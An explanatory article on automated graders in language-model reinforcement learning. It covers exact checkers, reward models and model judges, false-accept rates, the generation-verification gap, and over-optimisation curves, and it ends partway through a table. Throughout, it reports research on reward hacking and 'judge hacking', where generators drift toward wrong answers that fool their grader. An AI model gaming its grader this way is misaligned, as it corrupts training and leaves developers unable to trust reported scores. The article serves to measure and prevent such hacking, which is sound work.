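# Keeping an AI generator's outputs within the range its automated grader can judge

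## One model does the work, another marks it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many of their skills by trial and error. The model, called the *generator*, produces an output, a *grader* scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a short program, a second model, or the same model given different instructions. Its scores are meaningful only for outputs it can judge correctly, and training can lead the generator to produce outputs the grader can't judge correctly. Anyone who trains or tests models this way has to prevent that, or at least notice when it happens.

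Early systems of this kind mostly took their scores from a model that had learned people's preferences. Developers have since moved towards fixed programs that check answers, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) recounts, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train models to reason. For many tasks, such as medical advice and research planning, no program can check the answer, so developers still rely on a grader that can be wrong.

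### The training loop

In each turn of the loop, developers draw a task from a stock of problems, or a model writes one. The generator responds, usually several times, and the grader scores each response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the generator's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers, too many for a team of people to mark. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

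The algorithm was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. An answer with reward r gets the "advantage"

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far the generator may move. If 4 of 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, each of the four gets about +1.73 and each of the twelve about −0.58. If all sixteen score the same, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing, which, as *RePO* (2025) notes, happens most on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. DeepSeek still used GRPO for the specialist models behind its later V4 series.

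The grader's score is the only information in the formula about whether the answer is right. A wrong answer that the grader accepts therefore gets the same update as a correct one, and the generator becomes more likely to produce it again.

In the more familiar version of the loop, the tasks come from outside and the generator produces the answers or, in a simulation, the behaviour of a person such as a pupil. But the generator can also write the tasks. A *task generator* sets a problem, a *solver* (often a copy of the same model) attempts it, and the grader marks the attempt. Researchers call this self-play. A model that writes answers gets beyond what its grader can judge by producing wrong work that looks right. In self-play, the grader has no answer key for a newly invented problem, so the task generator can get beyond it just by posing a problem that it could not mark, whoever answered.

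### Four kinds of grader

An *exact checker* marks work by a fixed rule. For DeepSeek's mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Comparing only final answers lets a lucky guess pass. Similarly, a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Programs that verify formal proofs are stricter and accept no invalid step, but they cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended.

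Where there is no answer key, a developer can sample many answers from the generator and treat the most common one as correct. This answer is called a *pseudo-label*. Choosing it by *majority vote* cannot catch an error that most of the sampled answers share. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), three rounds of training on pseudo-labels raised one mathematics model's average score from 37.1 to 40.3 and another's from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or did harm. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the pseudo-labels had accumulated.

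A *learned reward model* is a neural network trained on examples to score responses, typically using pairs in which a person or another model preferred one response to the other. Its scores are usually accurate for responses like those it was trained on, but it can misjudge a response with a fault that none of them had. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on 66,000 pairs, and they kept the preferred and rejected responses to comparable lengths so that the network would not learn to reward length. This precaution addresses one misleading feature that they knew about in advance, but a reward model can also learn to reward any other feature that happened to separate the good responses from the bad ones in its training data.

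The last kind is the *language-model judge*, a general-purpose model instructed to mark answers. In one of the experiments in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge checks an answer to a health question against a rubric, a list of criteria, and gives a yes or no on each. A formula then adds up the weights of the criteria met, some of them negative, to produce the reward. Judges are easily swayed by presentation. Yu and colleagues tested them on 150 examples chosen to expose a weakness for length, formatting or tone. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1 preferred the better response 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, which is below chance. A rubric brought both to 75%. However, a rubric cannot supply missing knowledge, so a judge that does not understand the chemistry in an answer will not mark it well with any rubric.

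Chen and colleagues rank these signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's agreement with itself at the bottom. They observe that systems have improved most where the grader ranks highest, though they call this a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law. The strictest graders are the most reliable, but they apply to the fewest tasks.

### Why marking can be easier than doing

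A grader no more capable than the generator is useful only if marking is easier than doing, which it often is. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of sudoku, where the solver has to try many candidates but anyone can check a completed grid. Antiderivatives are similar. Finding a function whose derivative is x·eˣ takes a technique that students spend weeks learning, but a student can check the proposed answer (x − 1)·eˣ by differentiating it, which gives eˣ + (x − 1)·eˣ = x·eˣ.

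*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference in difficulty between producing and checking answers to the amount of search required. Anyone with a checker could in principle produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, but there may be astronomically many candidates. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether a cleverer method can always avoid this search.

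For many tasks, none of this holds. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet like "Eat only bison and broccoli" in a sentence, but evaluating it would take years. A long proof with one subtle flaw is also hard to mark, because the checker has to get through every line, and a flaw that escaped a capable author is probably not obvious. Research plans are harder still, because much of what would show whether a plan is good emerges only when somebody carries it out. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals with reviewers' scores for soundness, on which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic.

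Checking becomes trivial with an answer key or a thorough set of tests, but someone has to write them first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that the usual comparisons between solving and checking take this step for granted because they give the checker a standard, and writing a standard is itself a generation task. It also cites a study of software testing in which models were better at writing the expected results of tests than at recognising correct ones.

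### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition that checking is easier into a quantity. Let f be the generator and J(f) the average true quality of its answers, which is simply its accuracy when answers are right or wrong. Let g be the grader and û(x, y) the score it gives to answer y on task x. A function w converts scores into weights, in the simplest case 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling, gives a new distribution of answers, f[w(û)]. The *generation-verification gap* is

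gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

or, in words, how much more accurate the answers are after the grader has filtered them than before.

Their example has five answers to a question about babysitting pay, three of them correct, for an accuracy of 60%. The grader accepts three answers, two of them correct, so accuracy after filtering is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The grader got two of its five verdicts wrong, rejecting a correct answer and accepting an incorrect one. A positive gap means the grader's verdicts carry some information, which is much weaker than being reliable.

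A generator that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each task by the largest gain possible and averages the results over tasks. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 out of 40, or about 17%.

They measured both quantities on several families of open models that marked their own answers to mathematics problems. With some grading methods, notably when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in the model's initial training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Under nearly every method, the smallest models gained nothing from marking their own answers, even though they got a fair number right.

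Song and colleagues then varied the generator and the grader separately. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the Qwen-2 family on grade-school word problems, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Generator | 0.5B grader | 1.5B grader | 7B grader | 72B grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 8.41 | 13.38 | 24.91 |
| 1.5B | 5.16 | 5.27 | 11.84 | 21.60 |
| 7B | 4.88 | 5.29 | 4.66 | 11.48 |
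| 72B | −4.10 | −1.51 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

Filtering with the 7B grader improves the smallest generator's answers by more than 13 points and the largest generator's by less than one. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that become harder to detect as the generator improves. Part of the decline must also come from stronger generators making fewer errors to remove. But this cannot explain why the answers that the small graders selected from the largest model were worse on average than its unfiltered output.

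A task that is easy to check in principle doesn't guarantee a gap either. The 72B Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of 4-by-4 sudokus and filtering added 17 points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect, after the fact, that most models' training text contained plenty of mathematics being checked and very little sudoku. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. They argue that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking adds little.

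The trivia result now looks too sweeping. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could state it. More exposure to a fact usually closed the gap. GPT 5.4 showed a similar pattern on real facts with moderate coverage in its training data. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time when asked directly, yet it accepted the true score in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%. The results may differ partly because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song's models marked their own, including wrong answers they were already inclined to give.

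### Competence range

So it makes little sense to call a grader accurate without saying on what. A grader's *competence range* is the set of tasks and answers on which its error rate stays within a stated tolerance. If a developer accepts 5 wrong verdicts in 100, the range includes every kind of work on which the grader makes no more errors than that. Changing the questions can take a grader outside its range. GPT 5.4, for example, judges old basketball scores fairly well but does poorly on old lottery numbers, which few people write about. Changing only the answers can also take a grader outside its range, as suggested by the table, in which each column has one grader and one set of questions.

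A grader that can answer a question correctly may still misjudge other answers to it. Davidson and colleagues trained models on an invented fact, then on a changed version of it. The models then gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

The central difficulty is that the generator changes with every update, while the range of answers a fixed grader can judge stays the same. An error rate measured before training may therefore describe answers that the generator no longer produces. The updates also favour whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the grader accepts. When training gets more wrong answers accepted instead of producing more correct ones, it is called *judge hacking*.

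Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen generators exploit them in large-scale training. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero against rule-based checkers for all of its 10,400 steps. For general helpfulness and safety they had no exact checker, so they used reward models when training DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer exposure risked the same exploitation.

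## What a grader can mark reliably, and how to measure it

To measure a grader, a developer needs answers whose correctness is known from another source. The grader marks them, and the developer counts four outcomes: right answers accepted (true positives, TP), right answers rejected (false negatives, FN), wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) and wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN).

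### Accept rates and base rates

The *true-accept rate*, t, is the share of right answers that the grader accepts. The *false-accept rate*, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

t = TP / (TP + FN)

f = FP / (FP + TN)

The share of invalid work a grader rejects and the share of valid work it accepts mean little separately, since a grader that rejected everything would stop every attack. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid work but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid work. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the adversarial submissions and 23% of the valid ones.

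Usually the developer wants to know what share of the accepted answers are right, which also depends on how often the solver is right. If the solver is right with probability p, then

share of accepted answers that are right = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

How far a grader's accepted answers can be trusted depends on how often the solver is right. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 80% of the time, 1,000 answers include 800 right ones, of which the grader accepts 720, and 200 wrong ones, of which it accepts 40. So 720 of the 760 accepted answers, or 95%, are right. If the solver is right only 10% of the time, the same grader accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 33% of the accepted answers are right. To get back to 95% with the weaker solver, the grader would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong answers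 instead of 20%.

This matters most for new, hard problems, where the solver is usually wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable graders, cites a language-model grader that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500 mathematics problems. If the solver were right 10% of the time, only about 22% of the answers this grader accepted would be right. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With the same solver, about 77% of the answers it accepted would be right. The stricter grader therefore looks much better for hard problems, even though it rejects more right answers. But the wrong answers in AceMath's test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to catch than a generator's real mistakes.

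The problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. The grader in the worked example gives the correct verdict 88% of the time with the strong solver and 81% of the time with the weak one, a seemingly small drop. But rejecting every answer from the weak solver would be correct 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about the opposite case, where only 10% of the candidate answers are wrong and a grader has to be more than 90% accurate to beat accepting everything.

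### AUC and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Many graders give a score, and the developer chooses a threshold for acceptance. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ P(scores equal)

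An AUC of 1 means that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the formula reduces to ½(1 + t − f), which is 0.85 in the worked example. The AUC doesn't depend on how often the solver is right, so it is useful for comparing graders, but a developer can't use it to work out how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

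The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, and a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth gets 0. It changes with the mix of answers. In the worked example, it is 0.66 with the strong solver and 0.47 with the weak one.

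A judge's AUC can also be misleadingly high when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A judge that never read the answers, but gave high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones, would have an AUC of 0.9, because 90% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones belong to easy questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, therefore recommend comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question, which would give this judge an AUC of 0.5.

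### Two axes: the questions and the generator

What a grader can mark reliably depends on both the questions and the generator that answers them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

They sampled 20 answers per question from open models, which fell into a weak group and a strong group. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak generators were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the ranges were 34% to 43% and 56% to 69%. The strong models were generally newer or larger, so moving from the weak group to the strong one imitates generators improving while the grader stays the same.

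Singh and colleagues then trained three open models as judges (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B), using answers from either the weak group or the strong group. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same generator. The judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Write Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy, on strong generators' answers, of a judge trained on weak generators' answers. Their two main measures are

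FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is how much an old judge's accuracy changes when it marks outputs from stronger generators. RefreshAdvantage is how much better a judge trained on the stronger generators would mark them.

On DeepScaleR questions the judges had not trained on, FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and training method, from −0.9 to −6.2 points. RefreshAdvantage was always positive, from 0.3 to 7.6 points. In the worst case for FutureProof, a Mistral-24B judge scored 71.4% on weak generators' answers and 65.2% on strong generators' answers. Training it on strong generators' answers instead raised the second score to 71.1%. Both effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4.

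Out-of-date training data can't explain all of this. Even before they were trained as judges, the same three models were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on DeepScaleR answers from strong generators than on those from weak generators. Some of the drop is probably because strong generators make mistakes that are harder to spot.

A judge's accuracy could fall even more on new questions than on answers from new generators. The most accurate judge, a Mistral-24B trained on strong answers, scored 81.3% on new answers to questions from its training set and 71.1% on answers to questions outside that set.

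A question can be unfamiliar without being difficult, though. *Variation in Verification* (2025) provides better evidence about difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models mark one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and measured each question's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Question difficulty and generator strength caused different grading errors. Graders rejected a larger share of correct answers on harder questions, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. They accepted a much larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the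 difference can't be explained by strong generators failing only on hard problems. When they read examples, they found that weak generators tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

As training proceeds, the generator gets stronger and the questions get harder, so we should expect the grader to reject more right answers and accept more of the wrong ones.

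### Can a model grade what it cannot solve?

Zhou and colleagues found that graders sometimes reject right answers to hard problems because they make mistakes when solving the problems themselves. The grader often worked out its own solution and compared the results. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the grader's solution. Many researchers claim in some form that a model can't grade what it can't solve, and this finding fits that claim.

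Chen, Wei and colleagues turned the claim into a formula. Suppose a judge with no answer key works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts a candidate only if the two match. Suppose also that there are k possible answers and that the judge, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong ones. It then accepts right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), so

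AUC = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

A judge that can solve 60% of four-option questions accepts 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.73. If it solves only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the AUC is 0.5 and its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With free-text answers, two independent mistakes rarely coincide, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the fraction of questions the judge can solve. For the judge that solves 60%, this is 0.8.

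They tested the idea by recording judges' scores during optimisation runs in which an exact checker made all the decisions, so the judges' scores did not affect what was selected. The judges were no better than chance on research mathematics, where they could solve almost no problems, but usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. The researchers also warn against taking c from a published benchmark score, because the model may have seen the benchmark in training and some scores leave out questions on which it never reached an answer.

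*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar link. A model tried to repair corrupted responses, with and without feedback from a user. It then judged pairs of repairs that a smaller model had made, one with the feedback and one without. Its accuracy was 15.5 points lower on the queries it had been unable to repair without feedback.

Graders are generally better at marking problems they can solve, but they can also mark some that they can't. Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their claim that marking depends on solving to questions with a single answer, marked without a rubric or outside evidence. A grader can reject a physics answer because the units are wrong, check one step of a proof, or differentiate a proposed antiderivative, all without being able to solve the problem. There are exceptions even among simple questions with one answer, since Davidson's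 models could recognise some facts that they could not yet state.

Being a better solver doesn't always make a model a better grader either. Zhou and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the two abilities when they averaged over all questions, and a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, *balanced accuracy* (the average of the true-accept rate and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 65%, however good the grader was at solving. On hard questions in the other two subjects, it barely improved as solving ability rose. The best models in the study were GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so today's graders would presumably still reach that plateau, but on harder problems.

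### What a reference answer changes

A grader that is given the correct answer mostly has to compare it with the model's answer. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam and used GPT-5 to decide whether each final answer matched the official one. Where the official answer was a whole number, they checked GPT-5's decisions against fixed rules. The rules extracted an answer from 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 99.31% of those. Most of the 483 disagreements occurred because the rules extracted the wrong number from a long solution. When the final answer was unambiguous, the two disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses. The check doesn't cover fractions and algebraic expressions, which are harder to compare and are the reason for using a model as the grader.

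Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had the same judges grade the same answers with and without the answer key. Their 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, and a typical one asks for the median performance of a group of devices. They computed the true answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on one open model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of wrong answers accepted, then the percentage of right answers rejected.

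| Judge | With the answer key | With retrieved material | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1 / 2.3 | 8.9 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 40.9 | 45.7 / 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0 / 7.3 | 25.6 / 44.5 | 58.0 / 22.4 |

Only about 62% of the answers Claude Opus 5.5 accepted without the answer key were right, because its false-accept rate was 11.1% and the pool contained so few right answers. With the key, over 99% of the answers it accepted were right. The retrieved material, mostly passages from papers, barely helped Opus because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of devices.

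Opus did worst at grading the most accurate of the six systems, which could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time. Without the key, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that retrieved text. The rate fell to 26.0% when Opus saw the queries and their results, and to 0.8% when it had the key. The pattern Zhou and colleagues found with stronger generators thus also appears with a judge from late 2026.

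Average scores can hide these errors. With the retrieved material, Opus put the overall accuracy of the six systems at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, because the right answers it rejected balanced the wrong ones it accepted. That would be good enough for estimating an average but not for training, which rewards individual answers.

A reference solution must be correct to be useful. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that giving judges a false solution made their marks significantly less accurate, although they still ranked the answers in much the same order.

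For longer work there may be no single reference answer, only marking criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public procurement. GPT-4o marked the written part, a legal judgment on a case, using eight criteria from the official documents. Applying the law and analysing the facts carried 60 of the 100 points. GPT-4o's marks often differed from those of the official examining committee, which failed all three models on this part. Three candidates and one older judge model are limited evidence, but the contrast with the Korean exam makes sense, because official criteria list what to check, but checking whether the cited law is the right one still takes legal knowledge.

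### Shared blind spots

The formula for a judge that solves each question itself assumes that its mistakes are independent of the generator's. If both models learned from similar data, they may well make the same mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues show that the AUC is then ½(1 + c − ρ), where ρ is the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate. For the judge that solves 60% of four-option questions, independent errors give an AUC of 0.73. If all its wrong answers match the generator's, the AUC drops to 0.6. When ρ is at least as large as c, the judge does no better than chance, even if it solves far more questions than it would by guessing.

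An average false-accept rate doesn't show whether a grader misses the same mistakes every time. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers. If each wrong answer has an independent 20% chance of acceptance every time the grader marks it, requiring three acceptances cuts the rate to 0.8%. But if a fifth of the wrong answers contain a mistake that the grader always misses, the rate stays at 20% however many times the grader checks. A grader can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the false-accept rate as varying from one wrong answer to another, and concludes that developers have to measure it on the generator's own errors.

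The risk should be greatest when generator and grader are copies of the same model, as they often are in self-play. Direct evidence about model families is more limited. Singh and colleagues excluded each judge's base model from the generators used to train that judge, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of shared families. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent work that found grading across families particularly effective.

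Favouritism is a separate problem, in which a judge prefers answers from its own model family whether or not it shares their mistakes. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested for it by having two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol mark the same answers to puzzles. It found no sign of favouritism when the judges had a clean reference answer. With an earlier, fragmentary reference, Claude Opus 4.8 had marked Claude models 1.4 points higher than the other judges did. A clear reference leaves little room for favouritism or shared mistakes, but most self-play lacks one.

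### Fields with little to measure against

Every measurement above requires answers already known to be right or wrong. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists proof checking, program execution and game rules as the formal fields where exact checkers work. Elsewhere, developers usually rely on human opinion. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or much of the theory behind AI safety, experts may disagree about whether an argument works, and no experiment is likely to settle the question soon. Developers cannot calculate a grader's false-accept rate without an agreed verdict.

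Agreement with experts is the obvious substitute, but it is a limited measure because experts disagree with each other and can be wrong. Even on school-level physics questions, human markers differed from the majority mark by an average of 5.1% of the marks available. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may not be a reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases and inconsistencies. If a judge disagrees with a panel of philosophers, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

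A developer could instead test the grader on questions with known answers and hope that the result carries over. Singh and colleagues found a ten-point drop between familiar and unfamiliar questions within a single set of mathematics problems, which is a reason to doubt that the result would carry over to philosophy. The developer could also plant flaws in arguments that experts accept and count how many the grader finds, but planted flaws may be much easier to find than the mistakes a capable generator makes by itself.

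## What training does to a grader's mistakes

A developer usually tests a grader on answers drawn at random, but training favours whatever scores well. Answers that the grader overrates can therefore come to dominate the generator's output, even if they were too rare to show up in the test.

### Picking the best of n

Selection can cause this even without training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the generator writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 10% of answers are right, 5% are wrong but outscore every right one, and the remaining 85% are wrong and score below every right one. On a random sample of answers, this grader looks excellent because it ranks a right answer above a wrong one 85 times out of 90, for an AUC of 0.94.

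The pick is right if the batch contains at least one right answer and none of the misleading 5%. The chance of no misleading answers is 0.95ⁿ, from which we subtract the chance that every answer is of the low-scoring kind:

P(pick is right) = 0.95ⁿ − 0.85ⁿ

| Answers sampled (n) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pick is right | 10% | 39% | 37% | 4% |

The best result is 40%, at n = 10. Up to that point, extra samples help because they turn up right answers. By n = 64, the batch contains a misleading answer 96% of the time, and the grader always ranks that answer first.

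Rarer mistakes only take more samples to find. If one answer in 1,000 is misleading, a test on 100 random answers has a 90% chance of missing the problem. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one misleading answer, which the grader will pick.

The same rise and fall occurs with real graders. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. When an estimate of the grader's uncertainty was subtracted from each score, so that unfamiliar-looking answers ranked lower, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

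Training compounds a grader's mistakes, because the answers the grader accepts become more common in the next batch. With GRPO, a wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only one of 16 accepted, compared with +1.73 if it is one of four accepted. A grader's mistakes therefore have the most influence on hard questions, where the generator produces few right answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts before training which loophole a generator will exploit first. All the exploitation it reports took place on hard questions.

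### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a generator against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the generator's outputs.

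They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is how far the generator's distribution of answers, π, has moved from its starting distribution, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over answers y from π of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 at n = 8 and 3.2 at n = 64. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

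best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves at first and β is how fast the grader's mistakes eat into the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a score of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance the generator can usefully move and the most it can gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

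Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely learned anything. Generator size mattered less than one might expect, as generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random noise in the grader can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is real, so the generator never gets worse.

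Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so the curves may look different with human judges. The general pattern has held up, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to the scaling law. It finds that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. Once K passes the limit set by log M, allowing more divergence doesn't improve performance. Doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

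Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that the problem is worse on harder tasks. After the generator wrote each step, a grader scored the partial solutions, and the generator continued only the best. They compared this search with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently, and counted the problems for which at least one solution was right.

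The search did better at every difficulty level of the MATH benchmark with a single solution, but worse at every level with 32. For a grader trained to predict whether a partial solution would succeed, the deficit grew from 3 percentage points on the easiest problems to 24 on the hardest, or 33 if its training had left out the hardest level. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the grader had at some point discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. Developers would most want guided search to work on hard problems, because right answers are rare there.

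### Training against a fixed judge

In Gao's curves, the generator improves before it gets worse. This doesn't always happen when a language model grades answers without an answer key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems.

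Eight language models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families served as judges, in 12 pairings with the generators. The judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a number between 0 and 1 based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with eight answers to each of eight problems per step. Nothing kept the generator close to its starting point. Each pairing had two to four runs.

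For each pairing, Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training. If f₀ is the false-accept rate at that threshold before training and f is the rate later on, the *fooled fraction* is

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

The value h is 0 if the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. With the 0.5B generator, the 7B Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%, so h was about 0.37.

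The table gives each judge's AUC before training, the percentage of held-out answers it accepted at the start and at step 150, the generator's accuracy at step 150, and the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

| Generator | Judge | AUC | Accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (33% at start) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47 → 58 | 33 | 0.37 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57 → 91 | 25 | 0.82 |
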